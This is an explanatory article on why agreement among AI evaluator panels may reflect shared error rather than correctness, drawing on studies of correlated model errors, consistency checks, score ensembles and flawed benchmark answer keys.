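# Ambiguous, underdetermined and novel test items for telling genuine agreement among AI evaluators from shared error

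## What agreement among AI evaluators is taken to show

An AI evaluator is an AI model that judges something, usually another model's output. Most evaluators today are large language models, like those behind ChatGPT or Claude. A developer gives the evaluator a question, another model's answer and marking instructions, and the evaluator returns a verdict, such as "right" or "wrong", a score, or a choice between two answers. According to *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026), evaluators mark benchmarks (the standard tests developers use to compare models), filter the text that new models learn from, supply the reward signal in training, and monitor systems already in use. Human annotators could do this work, but they cost more and there are fewer of them.

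A single evaluator has its own biases and may, for example, favour answers that resemble its own or whichever answer comes first. So developers often give the same items (test questions or cases) to a panel of several evaluators and compare or combine their verdicts. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) describes a 2024 proposal by Verga and colleagues, whose panel of smaller models from different families matched human judgements more closely than one large model did, at a seventh of the cost.

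Many evaluators also print a reasoning trace, the written steps that appear before the answer. A trace often helps readers, but it may not describe the process that produced the verdict.

The argument for trusting a panel that agrees dates to 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet worked it out for human juries. If three evaluators are each right on 80% of yes-or-no items and their errors are independent, all three are right on 51.2% of items (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) and all three are wrong on 0.8%. When they are unanimous, they are therefore right about 98% of the time, compared with 80% for each evaluator alone.

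The argument that agreement indicates correctness is stronger when a question has many possible answers, because only one of them is right and evaluators that make mistakes can arrive at different wrong ones. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, tested this by having one model write twelve candidate solutions to each problem and comparing ways of choosing among them. On 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, a majority vote among the twelve picked the right answer 36.7% of the time. Choosing by the agreement of four models from different developers, each of which had solved the problem separately, raised that to 56.7%, the highest rate possible with those candidates.

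So agreement sometimes carries information, but this assumes that the evaluators' mistakes are unrelated, which may not hold. Liu also measured how often every model on the panel gave the same wrong answer. This happened on none of the competition problems, 3% of a set of graduate-level science questions, and 14.3% of a broad-knowledge test with ten options per question. Gorbett and colleagues call it false agreement when two evaluators accept the same false claim. Counting matching verdicts cannot distinguish this from two evaluators both being right.

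### Four explanations of the same agreement

In February 2026 a Mastodon user told four chat assistants that they wanted to wash their car and asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all recommended walking, according to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026). The right answer is to drive, since the car has to be there. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a follow-up on 53 models in which only five answered correctly across repeated trials.

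Suppose an assistant has answered this question and every evaluator on a panel gives the answer the same verdict. What might explain their agreement?

The evaluators may all have correctly worked out that washing a car requires bringing the car, and marked "drive" as right for that reason. That would be genuine convergence, and the sign of it is that their verdict would change if the right answer changed. If the errand were to buy a gift card at the car wash (an example from Li and colleagues), the same evaluators would mark "walk" as right.

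They may instead share a mistaken heuristic, a rule of thumb that works on most cases but fails on this one. The obvious candidate is "It's close, so walk". Li and colleagues varied the distance for seven models with publicly available weights and found that six leaned towards walking when the car wash was near. Those six switched to "drive" only at distances somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres, as a person would when deciding how to get to a coffee shop.

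A bad heuristic can also produce the right verdict. A model might have learned that "drive" is the safe answer to walk-or-drive questions, in which case it would recommend driving for the gift card as well. Li and colleagues tested for this with 100 pairs of everyday scenarios, in which a small edit to one fact (such as changing a couch to a lamp) removes the hidden obstacle and reverses the sensible choice. Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly every time the obstacle was present, but it still made the cautious choice in 18% of trials when the obstacle was gone, compared with about 10% for human raters. All ten models tested made this error more often than the opposite one. A panel's agreement on "drive" therefore does not show that its members took the car into account.

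A third possibility is that they memorised the same answer. The Mastodon post drew 943 comments on the forum Hacker News, and text like that ends up in training data. In IBM's *The viral "car wash" LLM challenge doesn't mean what you think*, the research scientist Marina Danilevsky says the puzzle no longer works for this reason: "It's been learned." She offers no test of this opinion, though Li and colleagues also allow that exposure to the viral question may have raised their models' scores. In July 2026 they asked ten models a similar but more telling question, whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, and the average model chose to drive only 46% of the time. If a panel agrees unanimously about the car wash but disagrees about the tyres, memorisation becomes a serious possibility. Evaluators that have all memorised the same wrong answer from the web will also agree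 on it.

Finally, the format or wording of the item may lead all the evaluators to the same answer. The car-wash question offers two options and one number, and the number suggests walking. Nothing in the question leads the evaluator to consider what the trip is for. The text around a question also matters. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the car-wash question correctly 20 times out of 20 when it came with a short instruction to reason in a set structure. When the same instruction was placed inside a long prompt like those used in commercial products, the score fell to 6 out of 20 in one version and 0 out of 20 in another. Members of a panel normally get the same prompt, so a prompt that misleads one of them could easily mislead the rest.

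These explanations can overlap. The rule "it's close, so walk" leads to wrong answers only because the wording supplies a distance, and Li and colleagues found that accuracy on 19 of their scenarios rose from 70% to 84% as they toned down the misleading detail. Changing the question can still help distinguish the explanations. A format effect should fade when the question is rewritten in a different format, while a heuristic should persist across formats and give wrong answers when the decisive fact changes.

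When two evaluators reach the same verdict, similar reasoning in their traces is not by itself further evidence that the verdict is correct. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) prints the replies of Gemini and DeepSeek to the car-wash question side by side. Both wrongly recommend walking, and both support the recommendation with a numbered list of reasons. A reader who took this similarity as corroboration would become more confident in the wrong answer.

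Traces and answers can also part ways. Wu and colleagues wrote 1,145 requests that contain a hidden impossibility, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, often pointed out the problem, and in 86% of those cases it went along with the request anyway. (The items came through a filter that kept requests on which a strong model had failed, so the figure says little about everyday use.)

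### How often models make the same mistake

All this would be a curiosity if shared mistakes were rare. Two large comparisons indicate that they are common.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. Because two good models agree often just by being right, they looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and measured how often the two picked the same wrong option. Models choosing at random among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. The average was 60%, and 97.5% of pairs were above one third. On a second collection, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the average was 42%, compared with about 13% expected by chance.

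Common origin explains some of this. In the ten-option collection, coming from the same company raised a pair's agreement on errors by 6.6 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by another 7.6. The effect of accuracy is more worrying because it also occurs between companies. In the regression that Kim and colleagues fitted to the four-option questions, two models of average accuracy from different companies pick the same wrong answer on about 60% of the questions they both miss. If each model is one standard deviation more accurate than average, this rises to about 74%. Sharing a company adds only 2 points in that regression. Choosing the best model from each of several companies, as a careful person would when assembling a panel, therefore yields evaluators that err less often but are more likely to give the same wrong answer when they both err.

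When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the standard for grading other models, the judge overrated models weaker than itself because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own.

There are two reasons to read the 60% figure with some care. One third is the right baseline only if the wrong options are equally tempting, and they rarely are, because test writers include at least one plausible decoy. Also, where the official answer is wrong, two models that agree against it may both be right. The result shows that errors coincide far more often than they would under blind guessing, but not how much of the excess comes from the models and how much from the questions.

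The second, more recent comparison comes from law. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 four-option questions that legal experts had reviewed. When models failed an item, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the items, so the vote often discarded a correct answer.

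The 87% is not comparable with the 60%, because Manrique and colleagues give no chance baseline and a figure of this kind runs high when only a few models miss an item. If just two fail and choose different options, half of the failures still fall on one option. The majority score is firmer evidence. The 15 models average about 75% on these questions, so if their errors were independent, the majority would be right about 98% of the time, but it was right only 84% of the time. Some of that gap must come from questions that are hard for every model, which is a milder problem than a shared misconception. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found a similar shortfall on a different task, where nine evaluators provided about as much information as two independent ones.

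Only five of the Colombian items were answered incorrectly by all 15 models, and the likely causes vary. On two of them the correct option was "both" or "none", and the models chose a more concrete option instead. A third was about an official resolution whose text the prompt did not include. Manrique and colleagues classify the fourth as ambiguous and the fifth as depending on contested doctrine. A shared false belief about Colombian law is not the best explanation for any of the five, but this could not be inferred from the unanimous failure alone.

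### Ambiguous, underdetermined and novel items

Ambiguity and missing information ruin a test item meant to have one answer, but they are useful when the author includes them deliberately and knows which answers are defensible.

An ambiguous item has wording with more than one reasonable reading. For example, the answer to "The organiser moved Wednesday's meeting forward two days. Which day is it on now?" can be Monday or Friday. Such an item can show whether the evaluators notice both readings or all overlook the same one.

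An underdetermined item has a clear reading, but its information or requirements leave more than one answer open. The viral car wash puzzle becomes underdetermined if its first sentence is cut: "The car wash is 50 meters away. Should I walk or drive?" The answer now depends on an errand that isn't mentioned. If every evaluator confidently picks the same answer, their agreement points to a shared default, because the stated facts don't determine the answer.

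A novel item is one that could not have been in the evaluators' training data, or whose answer could not have been, such as how a court will rule next month. Agreement on a novel item cannot come from a memorised answer, but it can still come from a shared heuristic. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026), simulated groups worked on a classic reasoning puzzle and on another version with the same logical structure. Where agreement on the other version was nearly total, it was mostly on a wrong answer.

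The first step is to write down what each explanation predicts for the items, because almost any pattern of verdicts can be made to fit a favourite explanation afterwards. For a panel that agrees on "drive", correct analysis predicts a switch to "walk" for the gift card, while the rule that driving is safe predicts no switch. The second step is to check the existing items for wrong answers and unintended readings, or to write new ones. The evaluators then judge the items separately, and the last step is to interpret the pattern of verdicts against the predictions.

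## Why a single forced answer cannot separate correctness from shared error

In a forced-choice item, the evaluator must give exactly one answer from a fixed list. This makes marking easy but leaves little to compare, because two evaluators either pick the same option or they don't.

Suppose two evaluators answer 100 four-option items, nobody has the official answers, and the two match on all 100. They may both be right every time, or they may each be right on 90 items and choose the same wrong option on the other ten. Both explanations make 100 matches certain. An observation favours one explanation over another only if it is more likely under that explanation, so the matches favour neither. Anyone who thought shared error twice as likely as perfect accuracy beforehand should still think so afterwards, and another 900 items of the same kind wouldn't change that.

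Perfect agreement on 100 items is good evidence that the two evaluators are either very accurate or prone to the same errors, but it doesn't show which. If each were 90% accurate and they erred independently, both would be right on 81% of items. They would choose the same wrong option on another 0.3% (0.1 × 0.1 × 1/3, if the three wrong options are equally likely to be chosen). They would therefore match on about 81 items in 100, and the chance of matching on all 100 would be roughly one in a billion.

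An answer key would expose the ten shared mistakes at once. Evaluators mostly work where no key exists, but a developer can first test them on items that have one. However, a key can only be used to check answers, and different methods can produce the same answer. Suppose 100 items each ask which of two solutions to a maths problem is correct, and the correct solution always happens to be the longer one. Two evaluators that check the algebra will score 100, and two that pick the longer solution will give identical answers. The difference will appear only when a long wrong solution is paired with a short correct one and the two evaluators that go by length make the same mistake.

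A careful author would vary the lengths, of course. But an author can only balance the items against shortcuts that they have thought of.

### How much error two evaluators can share

Gorbett and colleagues express the risk as a formula. They consider only false claims and define the false-agreement rate, FA, as the share of these that both evaluators accept. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares that each evaluator accepts, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors (zero if one evaluator's mistakes are no guide to the other's). Then:

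FA = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂))

The formula follows from scoring each evaluator 1 for every false claim it accepts and 0 for every one it rejects. The product of the two scores is 1 only when both accept, so the average product is FA and the covariance is FA − p₁p₂. The correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, which for scores of 0 and 1 are √(p₁(1 − p₁)) and √(p₂(1 − p₂)). Rearranging gives the formula, which is an identity and so holds for any two evaluators.

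Suppose two evaluators each accept 10% of false claims. If their errors are uncorrelated, both accept the same false claim 1% of the time. If ρ is 0.3, the correlation term adds 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7 percentage points, for a total of 3.7%. A fairly modest correlation therefore nearly quadruples the errors that get past both evaluators. The second evaluator rejects about six in ten of the false claims the first one accepts, compared with nine in ten when their errors are uncorrelated.

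If ρ is unknown, the error rates alone still set limits:

max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ FA ≤ min(p₁, p₂)

The upper limit holds because the two evaluators cannot jointly accept more false claims than the more accurate one accepts. The lower limit matters only for bad evaluators. If one accepts 60% of false claims and the other 70%, they must overlap on at least 30%. For good evaluators with error rates of 10% and 5%, FA is 0.5% if the errors are independent and 5% if they overlap as much as possible, so FA can differ tenfold at the same accuracy.

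None of this makes up for the missing answer key, because p₁, p₂ and ρ all describe behaviour on false claims, and estimating them requires knowing which claims are false.

### Catching shared errors through contradictions

Gorbett and colleagues do find a way to detect some shared errors without a key. It relies on complement pairs, which are two claims of which exactly one is true. In one of their examples, the first claim is that 61 is smaller than 72 and the second is that it is larger. The method goes as follows:

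1. Give each evaluator both claims separately, and record whether it accepts each one.
2. Find the pairs on which an evaluator accepted both claims. It has contradicted itself, so it must have accepted a false claim, and nobody needs to do the arithmetic to know this.
3. Count the pairs on which both evaluators accepted both claims. Whichever claim is false, both evaluators accepted it.
4. Divide by the number of pairs. Each pair contains exactly one false claim, so the result is directly comparable with FA and can never exceed it.

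Gorbett and colleagues call this number the consistency floor. In their illustration, two evaluators judge 100 pairs and both accept the false claim on 10 of them. On 6 of those 10, they also both accept the true claim. False agreement is therefore 10%, and the floor is 6%.

The other four include joint flips like the one in the illustration, where both evaluators accepted "larger" and rejected "smaller" without contradicting themselves. Two evaluators that knew the right answer would be just as consistent but give the opposite verdicts, and without a key nobody can tell which verdicts are correct. In mixed cases, one evaluator accepts both claims and the other accepts only the false one. The first has contradicted itself, but this does not show that the second is wrong. Gorbett and colleagues prove that no further statistic computed from the verdicts can raise the floor without an assumption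 about which claims are true. Swapping the labels "true" and "false" within a pair turns agreement on the truth into a joint flip but leaves every recorded verdict the same.

The floor therefore works best on inconsistent evaluators. Training an evaluator to be consistent removes its contradictions but not necessarily its errors, so the floor can fall towards zero while false agreement stays the same.

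Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models with publicly available weights, from five families, on five datasets. The datasets covered simple facts, common misconceptions, yes-or-no questions about a passage, whether one sentence follows from another, and whether a film review is favourable. They took each model's verdict both from its "Yes" or "No" answer and from a probe, a simple classifier trained to infer the verdict from the model's internal activity.

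The floor accounted for 71–98% of false agreement in the models' own answers on the four datasets with usable complements. That range was high partly because these models say "Yes" too readily, which produces many contradictions. With that bias removed, it fell to 30–78%. On the three harder datasets, 8–37% of what a typical pair of models jointly accepted was false, and the floor could certify only 2–11%.

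Pairs of models from different families had about as much false agreement as pairs from the same family, although the standard advice is to build a panel from different families. With one type of probe, the average error correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but false agreement was only slightly lower across families, at 8.9% against 9.8%. With another type of probe, false agreement was slightly higher across families, at 8.9% against 8.4%.

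The formula explains most of this. Averaged over all pairs, false agreement on the first type of probe was 9.1%. Of that, 5.4 points came from the product of the error rates and would have remained even if the models' errors were independent. The other 3.7 came from correlation. Two of the five families contributed only one model each, and those models were less accurate than average, which raised the false agreement rate for cross-family pairs. Without them, the rate on the second probe was 8.4% for both same-family and cross-family pairs. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so it makes far more sense to measure a particular pair than to judge it by who developed the models.

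However, the family comparison used probes, and the models wrote no reasoning before answering. Evaluators that reason through a case in writing might share fewer or more errors.

### Scores have the same problem

Many evaluators return a score instead of a verdict. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that this finer scale does not help separate correctness from shared error.

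Suppose three judges score two essays. Essay A gets 7, 8 and 9, and essay B gets 5, 6 and 7. Perhaps A deserves an 8 and B a 6, and the judges are right on average. Or perhaps A deserves a 6 and B an 8, and all three judges overrate A by two points and underrate B by two because A sounds more confident. Both cases produce the same scores, and therefore the same spread between the judges. In general, adding any amount to an answer's true quality and subtracting the same amount from every judge's error leaves the scores unchanged, so no calculation on the scores alone can identify an error that all the judges share. Identifying one requires either a separate measure of quality or further assumptions.

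Afrin and Shihab also show that averaging judges' scores reduces only the error they don't share. Suppose each judge's error is the sum of a shared part c and a personal part u, unrelated to each other and to the other judges' personal parts. With J judges, the variance of the average error is Var(c) + Var(u)/J. The expected disagreement, measured as the variance of the scores around their mean, is Var(u) × (J − 1)/J, which does not depend on the shared part. If both parts have variance 1, going from one judge to four cuts the variance of the average error from 2 to 1.25, and a hundred judges bring it only to 1.01. This is one reason a large panel can have few effective votes.

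If a developer uses noisy human marks as the anchor, subtracting them from each judge's score puts the same noise into every judge's apparent error, where it looks exactly like a shared mistake. Afrin and Shihab propose measuring the errors against two anchors and keeping only what the two sets of measurements have in common. This cancels the noise if the anchors' errors are unrelated to each other and to the judges' errors. They suggest anchors that work in quite different ways, such as an exact checker and a separate judge. When they used two judge models from different families as anchors, the rankings correlated at 0.42 on school maths problems and at −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so the choice of anchor could change the conclusion on the open-ended prompts.

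But what if the anchor shares the judges' bias? Human markers may like confident prose too. Sunkavalli (2026), in *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation*, offers a way to estimate this, at the price of a strong assumption: that a single common factor causes all of the shared error. Each judge's score is then quality plus the common factor plus private noise. Each anchor's score is quality plus some dose of the same factor plus private noise. With at least two judges and two anchors, the covariances supply four equations:

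- between two judges: Q + S
- between the judges and the first anchor: Q + b₁
- between the judges and the second anchor: Q + b₂
- between the two anchors: Q + b₁b₂/S

Here Q is the variance of true quality, S is the variance of the common factor, and b₁ and b₂ measure how contaminated each anchor is. Four equations in four unknowns normally have a solution, although this fails when an anchor fully shares the judges' bias. We don't need to assume in advance that either anchor is uncontaminated.

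The method depends entirely on this assumption. A bias that affects judges and anchors equally goes into Q and counts as quality, which leaves the original ambiguity unresolved. Real panels have not fitted the model so far either, so for now the method is more useful as a warning than as a measurement. The model implies that every pair of judges should have the same covariance. Sunkavalli checked this on three people rating 431 stories and on six language models from six providers marking 499 items, and neither panel met the condition. Sunkavalli then ran the estimator on the six models anyway, using artificial anchors with known contamination of 0, 0.4 and 0.7. It returned 0.89, 0.96 and 1.03, so a clean anchor looked badly contaminated, and the last figure is impossible for a correlation.

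### Why shared mistakes are better evidence than shared successes

With an answer key, some agreements are more informative than others. The two evaluators discussed earlier, each 90% accurate on four-option items, might err independently, or they might have a common source and always give the same answer.

| Observation on one item | If independent | If common source | How strongly it favours a common source |
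|---|---|---|---|
| Same right answer | 81% | 90% | 1.1 to 1 |
| Same wrong answer | 0.33% | 10% | 30 to 1 |

Right answers match anyway, because there is only one way to be right. A matching wrong answer needs either a coincidence or a cause.

Since the nineteenth century, manuscript scholars have used shared mistakes to work out how surviving copies of a lost original are related. Two copies that share a correct reading need not be closely related, since both could have it from the original. But if they share a mistake, a copyist probably made it once and later copyists repeated it. Paolo Trovato, in a chapter of the *Handbook of Stemmatology* (Roelli, 2020), follows earlier research in dating the first systematic use of this principle to Gaston Paris's 1872 edition of a French poem about Saint Alexis. The University of Helsinki's *Error, conjunctive* gives an example from a commentary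 by Thomas Aquinas. The context calls for *omnia* ("all"), which one manuscript has, but two others have *divina* ("divine"). Two copyists are very unlikely to have made that substitution independently, so the two manuscripts are very likely closely related.

Some shared mistakes are only weak evidence of a common source. According to the University of Helsinki's *Error, indicative or significant*, a useful mistake is hard for several copyists to make independently and hard for a later copyist to correct. The same caution applies to evaluators. Suppose a decoy is so tempting that it fools each evaluator half the time. Two independent evaluators would then share the mistake on 25% of such items, and two with a common source would share it on 50%, so a match favours a common source by only 2 to 1, far less than 30 to 1.

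Examiners use the same reasoning to catch copying. *Assessing Unusual Agreement Between the Incorrect Answers of Two Examinees* (Holland, 1996) describes the K-index, which the American testing organisation ETS uses to assess whether two people's wrong answers match suspiciously often. *Catching Cheating Students* (Levitt and Lin, 2015) is a well-designed study of a science course with 242 students at an American university. On a midterm with 50 four-option questions, students in adjacent seats shared 1.1 more wrong answers than other pairs, against an average of 2.34. They also shared 1.2 more right answers, a small increase given that two typical students would share about thirty anyway. Among the 0.1% of pairs with the most suspicious matches on wrong answers, neighbours appeared about 62 times as often as expected by chance.

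Friends who sit together might also study together, and so pick up the same misconceptions. Levitt and Lin tested this explanation at the final exam. Students chose their seats as usual, staff recorded the choices, and then everyone moved to a randomly assigned seat. Pairs who had chosen to sit together but were separated showed no excess of shared wrong answers, so studying together was a poor explanation for the shared wrong answers on the midterm. Moving the students separated the effects of sitting together and studying together, which further analysis of the midterm answers could not have done.

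However, Lewis and Thayer (1998) point out in *The Power of the K-Index (or PMIR) to Detect Copying* that the index is useless when the person copied from made no mistakes, because there are no wrong answers to match. The approach also fails for the two evaluators that always picked the longer solution, since both scored 100 out of 100.

### What can break the tie

To distinguish two explanations, a tester needs an item on which they predict different answers. The tester can identify evaluators that go by length by shortening the correct solution without making it wrong and padding the incorrect one. Evaluators that check the algebra will still choose correctly, while those that go by length will choose wrongly. Often the tester should instead make an edit that reverses the right answer, as the gift-card errand does for the car wash. But two evaluators that both swap the meanings of "larger"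 and "smaller" will change their answers after each such edit and still be wrong, so the tester also needs to know the right answer to at least one version.

When an item has several right answers, evaluators can all be correct without matching. A college teaching note, *Designing questions to help prove copying*, suggests asking "What is 8?" and accepting both "it is an even number" and "it is a power of 2". Two good students who work alone should choose the same answer about half the time, while a copier will nearly always match. The one-half estimate assumes that both answers are equally attractive, which is doubtful for language models because they may well be biased toward the same phrasing. A shared bias of this kind isn't an error, so a tester would have to measure it before interpreting the matches. Asking for every defensible answer gives more to compare, since four options allow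 15 non-empty response sets but only four forced-choice answers. Problems with several valid solution routes are similar, because evaluators can all be right while taking different routes.

When nobody knows the right answer yet, the tester can sometimes wait for it. If the evaluators predict next month's court ruling, for example, the tester can later check whether they all made the same wrong prediction. But they could also all be right only because they share a rule of thumb that happened to work, such as always predicting that the court will uphold the earlier decision, so the test needs questions with a mix of outcomes.

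The remaining option is outside judgement from a human expert, a program that checks proofs, or a physical measurement. Its value depends on its errors having different causes from the panel's. Confident prose does not affect a proof checker, but it may sway a hurried human marker, whose agreement with the panel would then be little evidence that the panel is right.

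## Checking the answer key where models agree against it

An answer key is an outside judgement, and it can be wrong. When most of a panel gives one answer and the key has another, sometimes the key is wrong, sometimes the item has no single right answer, and sometimes the models share an error.

One question in GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems, is how many apples two neighbours, Marin and Nancy, eat in 30 days if each eats four a day. The correct answer is 240, but the answer key has 150. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, traced the mistake to the original worked solution, which in effect counts only one apple a day for Nancy.

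In another GSM8K problem, a man hires a carriage for four hours, the first of them free. The first paid hour costs $15 and each hour after that is "twice the cost", which can reasonably be read two ways. If it means twice the cost of the first paid hour, he pays 15 + 30 + 30 = $75, the answer in the key. If the price keeps doubling, he pays 15 + 30 + 60 = $105, the answer most models choose.

The third example comes from Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* Someone can't find a spoon, stirs their coffee with a pen, and regrets it because "it got full of ink". The question is what got full of ink. The answer in the key is the coffee, which is correct, but most of the models the researchers tested in early 2025 chose the pen.

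The vote tally looks much the same in all three cases. If the tester always trusts the key, evaluators that counted the apples correctly are marked as sharing a mistake. Always trusting the panel would make the pen the official answer, and the test would no longer detect a real blind spot.

### Finding the suspect items

Vendrow and colleagues wanted clean versions of fifteen older benchmarks. They gave each question to several leading models and read every question that at least one model missed. They expected good models to disagree with a wrong answer key, and to disagree with each other about a badly written question.

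Of the 3,062 text questions they checked this way, they corrected the keys to 26 and threw out 310 as contradictory, ambiguous or otherwise broken. (In one discarded problem, a farmer with ten stalls divides his new cows among "the twenty stalls".) Bad questions were about twelve times as common as wrong keys, but 193 of the 310 came from three reading-comprehension tests, where it is hard to list every acceptable answer in advance.

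Flaws in the benchmark caused 77% of apparent model errors on one set of simple word problems, 48% on GSM8K, and 10% on the test with the pen and the coffee. Because the rate varies this much, a tester can't apply one benchmark's rate to another.

Vendrow and colleagues also admit that their method misses any bad question on which every model agrees with the key, so their counts are minimums. All the models might, for instance, resolve an ambiguity the same way the question's author did.

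A stricter filter keeps only items that nearly every model fails. McGee, Smith and Cabrera (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, gave 73 multiple-choice statistics questions to 15 models and checked the original exam materials for every question that at most one model got right. Two keys were wrong. The other questions were hard, depended on an image, or needed a result from an earlier question that the models had not seen. Nobody could have answered that last group as the models received it, but the failures could be mistaken for a shared weakness in statistics.

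### What physicists found

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examines six physics benchmarks on which leading models seemed to do badly. Physicists reviewed apparent failures by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and attributed each to the model, the grader (the program or model that marks the answers) or the benchmark. A benchmark error could be a wrong answer key, an ambiguous question or a missing assumption.

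| Benchmark | Error cases | Benchmark | Grader | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| HLE-Physics | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| CritPt | 26 | 21 | not known | 5 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 32 | 30 | not known | 2 |

On the first three benchmarks, which draw on public exercises and exams, 148 of the 152 cases were not the model's fault, but 91 of those 148 were marking errors. In one, the model gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6) and the key had √6P/18. These are equal, but the marking program compared how they were written and gave no credit. So there is a fourth possibility to rule out before the other three, which is that the panel's answer agreed with the key.

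HLE-Physics is the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts. The reviewers looked at the 98 text questions that GPT-5.6-Sol failed on every attempt, with up to five attempts per question, and attributed 86 of the failures to the benchmark. One of these questions asks for the ratio of two quantities of the form 1 − cos θ. Neither quantity can be negative, but the answer key gave their ratio as −√2. The question's author had made an arithmetic error in the last line, and the correct answer was 2 − √2.

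This is strong evidence that a good model's disagreement with the key deserves attention, but it doesn't establish how often a *panel* of models is right when it disagrees with the key. The cases came from one model's failures, and the benchmark category combines wrong keys with questions that have no single answer.

The reviewers of the first four benchmarks were also not blind. They saw the model's response and a preliminary review written by an AI, either of which could have swayed them. Two reviewers read 196 of the 250 cases and agreed on 71% of them, and a third reviewer settled the rest. On HLE-Physics, 13 of the disputes were about whether the error was in the benchmark or the model's response. Even if all 13 had been ruled model errors, the model would have been wrong on at most 21 of the 98 questions. The main finding holds despite the reviewers' disagreements, though it could still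 be inflated if the AI's review biased them all in the same direction.

After the audit, GPT-5.6-Sol's score on HLE-Physics rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. The two scores cover different sets of questions, because Ansari and colleagues deleted the 86 faulty questions from the original 202 and kept 116. A score of 47.3% on 202 questions is about 95.5 correct answers. If all of those had been on the 116 remaining questions, deletion alone would have raised the score to 82%. Deleting 86 good questions that the model couldn't answer would have had the same effect. The evidence that the deleted questions were faulty therefore comes from the reviewers' verdicts, not from the higher score.

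CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 questions on the theory of solids and liquids, gives a better comparison. Reviewers repaired 29 questions and dropped only one, and the marking method stayed the same. GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. Dropping one question can't explain that rise, although clarifying a question may also make it easier.

Other parts of Humanity's Last Exam have similar problems, although the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) describe the exam's 2,500 questions as precise and unambiguous in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated, in an audit that Ansari and colleagues cite, that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the questions and answers with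 experts and models, and passed only 668 items in the first stage. An item could fail because of its wording or its answer, so the other 1,832 do not all have wrong keys.

The rate is high partly because the exam's makers kept questions that the models of the day got wrong, and a question with a wrong answer key easily passes that filter. They have since issued HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methodology page of the model-testing company Artificial Analysis, now lists HLE-Diamond among its current tests and the original exam under "legacy".

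### Do stronger models move away from the key?

Counting how many models disagree with the key doesn't distinguish a hard item from one with a wrong key. Suppose only 30% of models match the key on each of two items. On the first, the strongest models match it and the weaker ones don't, so the item is probably just hard. On the second, weak models sometimes match the key but strong ones almost never do, which suggests that the key is wrong.

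Land and Bikel separate them with item response theory, a statistical method that test designers developed for human exams. It describes the probability that a model matches the key as a curve:

P = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the item's difficulty. The number a sets how steeply the curve changes with ability, c is the probability that a very weak model matches the key, and d is the probability that a very strong one does. Their method has five steps:

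1. Record whether each of 114 models matches the key on each of 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks test AI judges, by asking which of two or more responses is best.
2. Set aside 137 items with a tied or invalid leading answer, and 1,685 on which every model that writes text gave the same answer.
3. Estimate each model's ability from the 16,300 remaining items on which better models clearly tend to do better. This keeps bad keys from distorting the scale.
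4. Hold the abilities fixed and fit each item's curve twice, once with d = 1 (the strongest models always match the key) and once with d = 0 (they never do).
5. Flag the item if the second curve fits the responses better, and rank the flagged items by how much better it fits.

This flagged 874 items. Among the top 200, excluding items where the choice was a matter of taste, 95% had a wrong key according to Land and Bikel's reference labels. Of all 874, 81% had either a wrong key or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the 18,290 unflagged items. That is still roughly 550 such items among the unflagged, compared with about 710 among the flagged.

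Many of the errors came from earlier benchmarks. One calculus problem asks how far prey dropped by a hawk travels before it hits the ground. The right answer is 209.1 metres, but the MMLU-Pro benchmark made the problem multiple-choice and listed 198.7 as the correct answer. JudgeBench, a test for AI judges, copied that answer, so it marks a judge correct for preferring a response of 198.7 to one of 202.7, even though both are wrong.

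The curve fitting helps less than one might think, since simply ranking items by how many of the ten strongest models missed the key gave 91.5% precision in the top 200. Curve fitting also needs a large panel. With 15 models instead of 114, its precision in the top 100 fell from 98% to 85%, and with seven it fell to 71%. A tester with a small panel might do as well by reading the items that its best models miss.

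### Shared errors can pass as corrections

Checking about 20,000 items by hand was impractical, so Land and Bikel had GPT-5.4 read other models' arguments for and against each key and judge whether the key was wrong. This check is weak when all the strong models share a misconception about an item. Their answers move away from the key, so the method flags the item. GPT-5.4 then reads their fluent defence of the misconception and may well share it and rule that the key is wrong, in which case the item counts as a successful detection.

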